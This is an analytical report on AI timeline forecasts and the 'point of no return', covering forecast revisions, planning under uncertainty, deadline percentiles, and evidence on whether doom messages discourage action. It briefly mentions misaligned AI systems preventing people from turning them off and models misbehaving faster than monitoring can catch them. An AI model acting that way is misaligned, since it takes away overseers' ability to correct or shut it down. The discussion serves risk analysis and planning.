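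A critic asked Greg Colbourn, who wants a global treaty banning superintelligent AI, how forecasters should decide whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Colbourn said the most relevant test for extinction risk would be whether AI can do AI research as well as the best people at the top companies. But people might have to cross the point of no return to settle a bet that used this test.

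No defender seems to have dealt with this part of the objection, though it applies to checking forecasts rather than making them.

Forecasters improve by checking their predictions against what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's figures for 2025 with actual outcomes and found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. Nobody can grade a forecast of the point of no return this way, so a planner who trusts one is relying on forecasters' record on other questions.

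### How wide the forecasts are

Planners have to start from forecasts of AI capability, since those are what forecasters publish. In a 2026 essay arguing for "broad timelines", Toby Ord collected several of these forecasts and found that even people known for short timelines are very unsure about the timing.

Kokotajlo is his main example. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

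Ord also divided the forecast by US presidential term. It implied a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current term, which ends in January 2029, a 35% chance for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later terms combined. Someone who planned for the most likely term would be planning for a case that Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen.

Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. The ranges for superintelligence are wider. A reader of the essay noted that Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195, and that the interval for Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with him, ran from 2028 to 2165.

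Ord thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape. Informed people disagree so much, he argues, that anyone who gives a narrow forecast is in effect assuming that almost all of their peers are wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted the main point but drew a weaker conclusion from it. Taking other people's views into account makes his median somewhat later, he said, but it also raises the probability he gives to very short timelines, so humility about the date isn't a reason to assume there is plenty of time.

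These forecasts also leave out any gap between the arrival of transformative AI and the point of no return. When a reader complained that Ord's threshold was vague, Ord replied that he forecasts transformative AI mainly to estimate the deadline for work on AI to have its effect, such as solving alignment or pausing development. He uses its arrival as a stand-in for the point of no return. If the two come at different times, a planner has to add a guess about the gap to a forecast that already covers most of a century.

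### How the authors of *AI 2027* moved their dates

Besides giving wide ranges, the same forecasters have repeatedly changed their forecasts, by amounts that are large compared with the length of the projects people might plan around them.

Eli Lifland said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025, that median had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. In November 2025, they added a note to the scenario saying that their medians had been later.

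Lifland's forecasts then moved later. His median date for AI that matches top experts was 2031 when the scenario came out. It was 2033 by July 2025, after corrections to the team's model, and 2035 by that November.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that measurements suggested the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was doubling faster, so Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also judged, because a new Claude model had impressed him, that an AI would count as an Automated Coder if it could handle tasks that take a human one year, rather than three.

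By August the forecasts seemed to be changing little. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made the dates slightly earlier and expressed somewhat more confidence in them because the evidence and modeling had improved. Three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive gave similar answers, which the update described as mildly encouraging. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post noticed that Kokotajlo had even lowered his probability of top-expert AI by the end of 2027, from 25% to 23%.

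Less than three months later, METR's findings at Anthropic changed the outlook. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

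The revision depends heavily on METR's estimate that AI was probably responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. A pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an extra 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7, the figure the forecasters used. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

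But METR labeled the 80% as a guess. 凤凰网 reported that the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR estimated the difficulty of the test questions. With the 80% share unchanged, AI's contribution would lie between about 1.1 and 2.5. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but the public version of its report omits the evidence, so outsiders can't check a step on which much of the new forecast depends.

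Other forecasters didn't move as far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the updates go in the right direction, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

Lifland's central date went from 2031 to 2035 and back to the late 2020s within about twenty months. Over that time, a five-year project would have looked sensible, then very sensible, then doubtful, even though the project itself hadn't changed. Revisions alone don't show that a forecaster is bad, since never changing a date as the evidence changed would be worse. The November surprise, an outcome with a probability below 4%, is stronger evidence of a problem. Good forecasters occasionally see such outcomes, but they would also be expected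 if the August distribution was too narrow.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done quite well. These results help a planner correct a forecast of capability, but they have no obvious bearing on how quickly political influence disappears.

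### Planning from a distance

One of Ord's two replies to people who think such uncertain dates are useless concerns vagueness. He asks readers to imagine hikers climbing a mountain that rises into the clouds. A faint haze gradually thickens until they can see only ten meters ahead, and later it thins out again. None of them could say when they entered the cloud, but the idea of being inside it was still useful before the climb, because it led them to bring a rope for the stretch with poor visibility and a camera for the view above it.

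Ord's cloud stands for AGI, but his argument also applies to a point of no return. A planner in 2020 didn't need to know its exact boundary to see that a ten-year career plan might produce results too late. But Ord himself says that such concepts become much less useful close up, and if the November forecasts are right, planners in December 2026 are close. The comparison is also weak because hikers can see the haze and turn around, while people who have lost the ability to detect misaligned AI may notice nothing unusual and can't go back.

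A more precise threshold wouldn't necessarily help. Ord considers the year in which AI could replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs. A planner would still have to work out how that year relates to the deadline for alignment. The forecast would also depend on the hardest 1% of jobs. People may reserve some of those for humans, for legal or personal reasons unrelated to the danger.

He also replies that waiting won't help much, because he thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will be left. Officials also shouldn't pick whichever plausible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because experts think it probably won't.

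Ord then shows how to plan with a probability, using the example of writing a book. He allows about five years for planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, getting it into print and waiting a year or more for it to have an influence. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. The book therefore keeps

(1 − 0.2) × 100% = 80%

of the value it would have if AI were no concern. A book worth 10 units falls to 8, which still beats a quick project worth 6 even if the quick project is certain to finish in time.

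A single date would give a writer the wrong answer about whether his book will take effect before the point of no return. Suppose he starts in 2026 and the book takes effect in 2031. If he treats his median forecast of 2038 as the deadline, the book is seven years early and loses none of its value. If he uses his 10th percentile, about 2029, the book is two years late and worthless. His full forecast gives an 80% chance that the book takes effect in time, which he could not get from either date alone.

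The calculation uses the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline, so it overstates the book's value if influence runs out earlier. Suppose the point of no return always comes two years before transformative AI, so that the book is too late if transformative AI arrives within seven years. Ord puts the chance of arrival at 20% within five years and 50% within about twelve. Interpolating linearly gives nearly 29% within seven years, so the book keeps about 71% of its value. Under the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes, which has a median of 2030, the book would keep less than half its value even without an earlier point of no return.

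Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after taking AI timelines into account. The best option is often several times better than the next best, so it can remain the better choice even when discounted by 20% or 50%. The guess is rough, but it counters the claim that planning is impossible if the date can't be known.

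### Which percentile is the deadline?

Some tasks can't wait until the median forecast date. Colbourn argued in 2026 that people trying to prevent extinction should instead treat the date by which there is a 10% chance of AGI as their deadline. Adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he wrote that if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, humanity would be doing far more than it is about AI. He read the forecasts as putting the 10% date in 2026 and concluded that a global treaty was already an emergency.

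The choice of percentile makes a large difference. These are the dates in the two forecasts from Ord's essay, which concern slightly different milestones:

| Forecast | 10% date | 50% date | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI matching top experts | 2027 | 2030 | 3 |
| Ord, transformative AI | about 2029 | 2038 | about 9 |

The medians are eight years apart, but the 10% dates are only about two years apart, which is a point in Colbourn's favor. People who disagree strongly about the most likely date may agree that the danger could come soon, so a government that wants to be safe in nine cases out of ten doesn't have to decide which of the two forecasters is right.

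Whether negotiators should aim for the 10% date depends on how much hurrying would reduce the treaty's chance of working. A treaty that takes effect by the 10% date has a 90% chance of being in time, and one that takes effect by the median has a 50% chance. If the extra years of negotiation would raise the treaty's chance of working, if it is in time, from 20% to 40%, the early treaty has a 0.9 × 20% = 18% chance of success and the later one has a 0.5 × 40% = 20% chance, so the later one is slightly better. The early treaty is better if it is more than five-ninths (0.5 ÷ 0.9) as likely to work as the later one.

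Three more years of negotiation, the gap between the dates in Kokotajlo's forecast, might not improve a treaty much, but nine years could. So Colbourn's rule is reasonable for an urgent safeguard that people can put in place quickly. But the size of the stakes doesn't determine whether to keep negotiating, because extinction is equally bad whichever treaty fails to prevent it.

Some projects are too slow for the rule of starting only those due before the 10% date, when the chance of having passed the point of no return reaches 10%. Suppose that chance grows because each year carries a 4% risk. The 10% date is then always about two years and seven months away, since 0.96^2.58 is about 0.9. A group following the rule would never start a five-year project, and Ord would never have written his book, even though a five-year project would have an 82% chance of finishing in time.

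The definition of the event also matters most in the early part of a forecast. One critic objected that a question Colbourn relied on from the forecasting site Metaculus counts an AI as weakly general if it passes a Turing test and does well at three narrow tasks, including the mathematics section of a school exam and an old video game. A system could do all that without endangering anyone. Colbourn answered that a single system that could do such different things would be general enough to do much else, including AI research. The critic replied that the question's wording allows a company to train a model on exactly those tasks. If the critic is right, the 10% date for that question is earlier than the 10% date for anything dangerous, possibly by years.

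### Should planners concentrate on the early dates?

Another reason to plan for an early point of no return, even if it is unlikely, is that work might accomplish more if AI comes soon. Greenblatt made this case in response to Ord, arguing that most people working on AI risk should focus on short timelines.

He thinks those worlds are more neglected and more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. They resemble the present, which makes it easier to choose work that fits them, and people think more practically about a near future than about a distant one. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to hold up better if AI takes longer than work aimed at long timelines would if AI came sooner. And he doesn't consider those worlds unlikely. He gave a chance of perhaps 25% that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five.

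Forethought, a research organization, reached a more mixed conclusion in January 2026. It compared how much good a given effort would do, which it called "leverage", if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is. It separated the good done by reducing the risk of an AI takeover from the good done by improving how things go if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

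In assessing the value of reducing takeover risk, the researchers estimated that the future is worth 30–50% more if the automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, assuming people avoid a takeover in both cases. A faster transition gives institutions less time to respond and makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. The researchers also rated the 2045 world worse than the 2035 one, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

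Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do equal good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this, and should concentrate on short timelines. It largely agrees with Greenblatt about these people.

It disagrees about money. Funders probably have more leverage if AI takes until around 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully without time to train people or build organizations. The community's resources have also grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply them by two to six, although more people would then compete for the best opportunities. People trying to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover probably have the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years.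 Greenblatt considers the importance of this work the best counterargument to his own position, though he doesn't currently accept it.

Forethought calls its note rough, and its numbers, including the threshold of 1.5 points, come from judgment rather than measurement. The distinction between kinds of work is more convincing than the numbers. A safety researcher can have more leverage if timelines are short, while a foundation with a large endowment may not.

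Leverage still has to be weighted by probability, so a better forecast can change which world a researcher should prepare for. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by 2 percentage points in the early world and 1 point in the 2035 world, and the future is worth 1.4 times as much in the latter. Leverage is then 2 in the early world and 1.4 in the later one. If the early world has a probability of 20% and the later one 40%, preparing for them is worth 0.4 and 0.56 respectively, so the researcher should prepare for the later world despite the lower leverage. If the probabilities are instead 50% and 30%, the values are 1 and 0.42, and the researcher should prepare for the early world.

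### Would a better forecast change anything?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the date can be known in time to use it. We can estimate the value of a better forecast from the invented choice at the beginning of this report, between a five-year project worth 10 and a two-year project worth 5. The long project had a 70% chance of finishing in time and the short one 95%, so the long project was better, with an expected value of 7 compared with 4.75.

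Now suppose the planner could learn the true date in advance. In the 70% of cases where there is time, they would choose the long project and get 10. In the 25% of cases where the point falls between years two and five, they would switch to the short one and get 5. That gives

0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.25,

so perfect knowledge adds 1.25. With the more pessimistic chances of 40% and 90%, the planner's best choice without further information is worth 4.5, while perfect knowledge would raise this to 0.40 × 10 + 0.50 × 5 = 6.5, a gain of 2. Knowledge is worth more here because the two projects were nearly equal, so the planner was more likely to choose the wrong one.

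Knowing the date doesn't help someone who would do the same thing whatever it was. Holly Elmore's complaint about timelines fits campaigners for a pause, and the November revision supports her to some extent. The AI Futures Project had already proposed domestic regulation and an international agreement before the revision. Afterward, Lifland and colleagues were more alarmed and in more of a hurry, but they still pushed in the same direction, calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

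Mowshowitz comes close to saying that governments and AI companies don't need a better estimate of the date either. He calls it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass the full point of no return in 2027, and he thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there will be more time. He is just as critical of plans that bet everything on 2027 and have no fallback if progress takes longer. Anyone who agrees with him on both points already needs a plan that works for most of the range of possible dates.

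That is good advice for a government, which can pursue several policies at once. It is harder for one person to follow, because they have to choose whether to spend the next six years on a doctorate. Forethought lists options whose value depends heavily on the date. Outreach to high school students, support for candidates in junior political offices and building an AI safety community in China all look better if AI takes until 2035 or longer. Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that already exist look better if it arrives by 2027.

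For such choices, even the range in the November forecast is uncomfortably wide. If the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 is 35%, a program for high school students has at most a 65% chance of producing results before such AI arrives, but if the chance is 65%, that falls to at most 35%. A donor might make a different grant depending on which figure is right, and in December 2026 nobody knows which one is.

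## Does a deadline lead people to give up?

Even an accurate forecast could do harm if the people who hear it stop trying. One form of this worry is logical. Effort after a point of no return achieves little by definition, so anyone who thinks the date has passed has no reason to act. The other form is psychological, and holds that people who hear that the date is near or past do less even when their effort would help. Defining the point of no return carefully can answer the logical claim, but settling the psychological one requires evidence about how people behave.

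### If the date has already passed

Some people think the point of no return has already passed, including the commenter who chose 1837 and the one who thought the soft point was behind us. *AI timelines and points of no return* describes the soft point as roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one and quite likely to come first. Vincent Fagot, commenting elsewhere, suggested that the economic and political forces behind the AI race can already withstand most foreseeable attempts to impede it.

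Even if they are right, planning could still be useful. Kokotajlo's definition measures influence from today's level, so whatever influence a group has left still counts. Fagot's claim covers only "most foreseeable cases", which leaves some in which people could slow AI down.

The definition doesn't guarantee that the remaining influence is worth using. Suppose a group of 1,000 people could once have lowered the probability of extinction by 10 percentage points and can now lower it by only 0.1, a loss of 99% of their influence. Divided equally, the remaining 0.1 points is a one-in-a-million reduction per member. With eight billion people alive, that is an average of 8,000 expected lives saved per member, and few careers do as much good. If their influence fell by another factor of 1,000, each member could expect to save eight lives, and some of them might do better by working on malaria.

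So giving up on AI can be reasonable, depending on how much influence is left and what else the person could do. The person can't learn either of these from the date having passed. The average may also overstate the case for staying, because the thousandth member could add much less than the first.

A mistaken belief can do more damage with the soft point, because that point depends on what people are willing to do. An AI that can prevent people from turning it off can do so whatever they believe. But if enough voters and officials conclude that nobody will ever restrict AI, they will stop asking for restrictions, and the conclusion may come true.

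### "Death with Dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a LessWrong post about how to act when success looks almost impossible. In the title, he called this MIRI's new "Death with Dignity" strategy. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the title and the final answer were April Fool's jokes and the rest was serious. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chances were so low that doubling them would mean going "from 0% to 0%", and he saw that few people can stay motivated by that.

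He suggested that they aim to raise the log odds of survival instead. If *p* is the probability of survival, the log odds in bits are

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Doubling the odds adds one bit from any starting point, but a bit is worth very different amounts of probability:

| Chance of survival | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
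| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |

A researcher who counts bits can always make progress. Counting bits also ranks AI projects correctly, since the project that raises the log odds more also raises the probability more. But the decision whether to work on AI at all depends on the last column. Yudkowsky seems to have taken that column into account. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked closer to a 50% chance, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard.

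*MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains why Yudkowsky would change the goal rather than the belief. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, even though one option is still better than the rest. Talking themselves into hope would distort their other beliefs and lead to bad predictions and silly decisions. Yudkowsky was especially worried about people who assume away one unpleasant fact after another. Someone relying on five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 0.03%.

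The best-known criticism accepts nearly all of this but objects to the name. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) points out that people associate the phrase with terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. It recommends the attitude of a losing player in the card game *Magic: The Gathering* who works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come. Its author thought this differed from Yudkowsky's strategy only in mindset. He also reported that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had made a leading alignment researcher lose motivation, though he didn't know how large the effect was.

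Commenters replied that a *Magic* player knows what is in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways AI could go well. A person who bets on the one route they can see may ruin others they haven't noticed. One commenter doubted that the advice would work for a whole community, since 100 people each betting on their own route could easily work against one another.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post wrote that it amounted to giving up, and another that it had brought them to tears. A third said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer expect the experts to do it. These comments make it unlikely that gloom affects everyone in the same way, but there are only a few, from people who chose to write, so we can't tell which reaction was more common.

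MIRI didn't stop working. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives MIRI's objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late". MIRI also expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. Its leaders had lost most of their hope in research and moved to work they thought there was still time for. The example is skewed in favor of those who defend deadlines, though, because people who give up entirely rarely publish a new strategy.

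*Success without dignity*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the odds instead, putting the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field working on the problem hardly grows and has no surprising breakthroughs. It gives each of three common arguments for doom less than a 50% chance of being right. Together they could still make a strong case, but if each independently had a 40% chance of being right, there would be a 22% chance that all three were wrong. In the table, a bit of progress is about 80 times as valuable at 10% as at 0.1%.

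Pessimists inside MIRI didn't agree on the odds either. In a survey about a year before Yudkowsky's post, the five MIRI researchers who responded put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. By the first three estimates, humanity was still on the steep part of the curve, where effort improves the odds most.

### What people do when they hear that AI is coming

The anecdotes come from a small community that thinks about AI risk constantly. Experiments with the general public haven't tested the effect of a forecast point of no return, but some have tested the effect of near dates and bleak predictions.

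Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of dates. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three texts predicting that transformative AI would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three texts raised concern but had no effect on policy preferences.

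This result counts against the hope that a near date will rouse the public, but it doesn't support the fear that one will paralyze them. Disbelief may explain it. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible to participants, who took the survey in March 2024. People who don't believe a date have no reason to despair over it. The experiment also concerned jobs and policy preferences, so it might have missed a drop in actual effort.

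*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) provides better evidence for resignation. Its survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries found that the public tends to expect AI to replace jobs rather than create them. In experiments in the UK and the US, participants read about one of these two futures. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that those who read about AI replacing workers had significantly less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to engage politically with AI.

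Randomized experiments produced the sort of withdrawal critics fear, but the text they used described a bad future without saying that it was too late to change it. Comparing a bleak future with a hopeful one also can't separate the effect of gloom from that of hope. Still, in LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests telling people that AI's future "is not predetermined" and that democratic choices can shape it, which assumes that a sense of inevitability is part of the problem.

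Believing that AI is coming doesn't seem to stop people from wanting to control it. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 US adults, found that 75% expected AI as good as human experts to be developed and only 15% expected something to prevent it. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove such AI safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published the survey.

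People who knew more about current AI were more likely to expect expert-level AI (86%, compared with 59% of those who knew least) and more likely to support strong regulation. If expecting AI made people give up, support should have been lower among those who knew more, although knowledge might increase both the expectation and the support. The survey asked about approval, which takes no effort, and people can want a pause but still think it useless to write to their representative about it.

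Messages about extinction may fail for reasons other than resignation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such messages haven't produced sustained mobilization because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Some of them work on campaigns, so they have a practical interest in what mobilizes people. If they are right about why extinction messages fail, removing the date wouldn't help much.

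### What climate research adds

Psychologists have studied "too late" messages more closely for climate change. A tipping point, past which the climate changes abruptly and may not recover, resembles a point of no return. *Tipping points ahead?* (2022) divided about 380 people into four groups and showed them either gradual or nonlinear predictions of climate change. The groups didn't differ significantly in perceived risk, negative feelings or how capable they thought they were of helping, individually or together. The experiment could have missed a small effect, with just over 90 people per group, but it would probably have detected a large loss of confidence.

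A July 2026 experiment seems to support the critics. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed 521 UK adults a simulated social media feed with both ordinary and apocalyptic climate headlines. The more manipulative people thought the apocalyptic headlines were, the less they intended to do about their own emissions. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of manipulativeness went with a drop of 0.13 points on a five-point scale of intentions. In the control group, someone who rated the headlines one standard deviation more manipulative than average would score about 0.2 points lower on intentions, roughly a third of a standard deviation.

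It is unclear whether the doom headlines caused this, because every participant saw them and there was no comparison group. Right-leaning participants found all the climate headlines more manipulative, and people who distrust climate news may have had weaker intentions to begin with.

The experiment also partly tests the causal explanation. Half the participants first watched a video warning them about emotional manipulation, which raised their suspicion of the apocalyptic headlines from 4.40 to 5.34. If each point of suspicion lowered intentions by 0.13, their intentions should have fallen by about 0.12. Instead, they were slightly higher than the control group's, at 3.32 compared with 3.28. The video may have motivated people in some other way and hidden a real drop, but the result doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that apocalyptic headlines make people suspicious and that this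 suspicion makes them less willing to act.

Stating an intention also takes little effort, so Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, measured work. After receiving one of 11 messages or a neutral text, their 3,055 participants in six countries could rest or click boxes quickly to earn donations for a climate charity. Only two messages had consistently positive effects. One made climate change feel closer, and the other presented climate action as patriotic. There was also some evidence that a "doom and gloom" message increased effort.

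This counts against the claim that gloom generally makes people stop trying, but the study could have excluded some people who did. Cutler and colleagues dropped anyone who missed more than 20% of the trials, partly because missed trials could indicate a lack of engagement. That removed 1,924 people, about a third of those who reached the task. Most were probably bored or distracted, but the group would also have included anyone a message had discouraged enough to stop responding.

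The climate evidence is an analogy, and it is a better guide to the psychology than to the size of the effects. Less warming is better than more at almost any stage, so a climate campaigner can nearly always truthfully tell someone who thinks it is too late that further cuts still help. After a hard point of no return in AI, it might be false to say that further effort helps. People can also cut their own emissions today, whereas someone with no connection to the AI industry can do little about misaligned AI except through politics.

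### Does the message make people feel powerless?

Defenders reply that a future deadline is a reason to act now. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) reports that when the *AI 2027* team's forecasts moved later, Kokotajlo took this to mean there was a narrow window for action. The article also mentions the worry that dramatic timelines could foster fatalism. Kokotajlo's reply is logically sound, because a group that will lose its influence in 2030 still has some in 2026.

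Whether people hear it that way depends on whether they think anything they do before 2030 will matter. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) distinguishes confidence that one can do something from response efficacy, the belief that doing it will make a difference. Even people who are concerned about climate change may not act if they think their actions don't matter. A deadline may well spur people on unless it destroys their response efficacy, in which case they will probably give up.

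The same date could spur some people to act and lead others to give up. An alignment researcher who hears "2030" can drop a seven-year project for a two-year one, as MIRI moved from research to policy. A first-year student may conclude, perhaps correctly, that their degree will finish too late, and then needs to hear about something quicker to do. A voter whose next national election is in 2030 may have nothing to switch to. If the date comes without a request for action, it sounds to that voter much like being told that other people will decide.

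Researchers could test this directly by borrowing the design of *Wired to fail?*, a climate experiment planned for spring 2026. Participants read that human psychology makes inaction natural, read about successful climate campaigns, or read an unrelated text, and then answer questions about fatalism. For an AI version, researchers could tell one group that the point of no return has passed, another that it is four years away, and a third that it is four years away and what they can do about it. The study would need to include AI researchers as well as the general public, and to record who was still working on the problem a year later.

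## Does a deadline create false urgency and cost credibility?

Even people who keep working after they hear a deadline may rush into the wrong projects, and if the date passes without a disaster, they may stop believing whoever announced it. Climate researchers have also written about this danger. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) makes the fullest case against deadlines.

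### How "2030 to 2052" became "12 years"

In October 2018 the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, concluded that at the current rate, global warming was likely to reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels in 12 to 34 years, between 2030 and 2052. News outlets soon ran headlines saying the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophic climate change.

The headline writers reported only the first year of the range and left out the other 22. They also dropped the word "likely" and the condition that warming continue at its current rate, although climate policy was meant to change that rate. Worst of all, they turned the IPCC's estimate of when the temperature would cross a threshold into a deadline after which it would be too late.

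Asayama and colleagues trace the problem to a long effort to express danger as a single number. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining it. From the mid-1990s they increasingly treated 2°C of warming as the limit, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5°C. Scientists had meanwhile found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, which let them convert a temperature limit into a budget of remaining emissions. Dividing the budget by yearly emissions gives the time left. For example, a hypothetical budget of 400 units would last ten years at 40 units a year. A countdown clock is based on current emissions, so it would show ten years, although halving emissions would make the budget last twenty.

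Asayama and colleagues understand why climate deadlines are appealing, but object to the effects they might have. Degrees and gigatonnes mean little to most people, whereas everyone knows what it is like to run out of time, and the youth climate movement suggests that a deadline can create a sense of urgency.

Policymakers who can't meet a deadline may extend it. They could redefine the carbon budget to let the temperature exceed 1.5°C for a while and come back down later, or turn to solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight but doesn't reduce emissions. Asayama and colleagues call this borrowed time, because someone would later have to remove carbon from the air on a large scale, or the deadline would have to keep moving. They cite psychological research on scarcity, which found that people who are short of something concentrate on the pressing task, neglect other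 matters and borrow without properly weighing the consequences.

They also warn that governments could use talk of an emergency to justify geoengineering or authoritarian rule. If the expected disaster doesn't happen by the deadline, people may decide that climate scientists raised a false alarm, even though the scientists never predicted a disaster for that year. The message also reaches mostly people who are already worried and alienates others whose support is needed for lasting policy.

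The paper is a commentary and doesn't measure any of these effects, but later events have tested part of it. In 2024, global warming exceeded 1.5°C for a full year for the first time. Mike Hulme, one of the paper's co-authors, told Grist that no scientific analysis had found a "cliff edge" at that threshold, and that he feared some people would now feel the game was over and become cynical. One year above 1.5°C doesn't show that the climate has passed the threshold, because climatologists define climate over twenty years or more. But if the long-term average is also passing 1.5°C, the warming has come sooner than scientists forecast, and the public could still see their forecast as a false alarm because other people had added a cliff edge to it.

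Hulme conceded that the 1.5°C target may have helped mobilize people at first, but he thinks it causes problems later, because people will have to manage climate change for generations.

### Where AI differs

Hulme objects to comparing climate change to an asteroid because warming is an incremental risk with no threshold at which the planet is destroyed. The comparison may be apt for AI, because people would pass a hard point of no return if a misaligned system became able to stop them from turning it off. The objection still applies to a gradual loss of political influence, which is much more like warming.

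In climate policy, extending the deadline is usually a way of avoiding the work, but many AI strategists want a later point of no return because it would give slow safety research time to finish. They could still gain that time in risky ways. For example, a company might keep deploying models it doesn't know how to align because its monitoring catches most of their misbehavior. This works only as long as the monitoring does, and AISI found that monitoring is getting harder.

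Climate scientists can point to measured temperatures and carbon dioxide concentrations, but AI strategists have no comparable way to measure how much influence people working to reduce AI risk have left. A forecaster who announces a point of no return therefore can't show doubters that it is getting closer. Nobody can show that the forecaster was wrong, either, and a forecast that can't be tested doesn't earn much trust.

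### A year in the title

The scenario *AI 2027* lost its range of dates in much the same way as the IPCC's estimate, but the loss began with its own title, which names a single year, 2027, that is earlier than both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. A reader of Ord's essay on broad timelines found this choice slightly disingenuous and would have preferred a year between 2028 and 2030. The reader predicted that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will say that tech enthusiasts are always wrong, and they may miss the point of the scenario.

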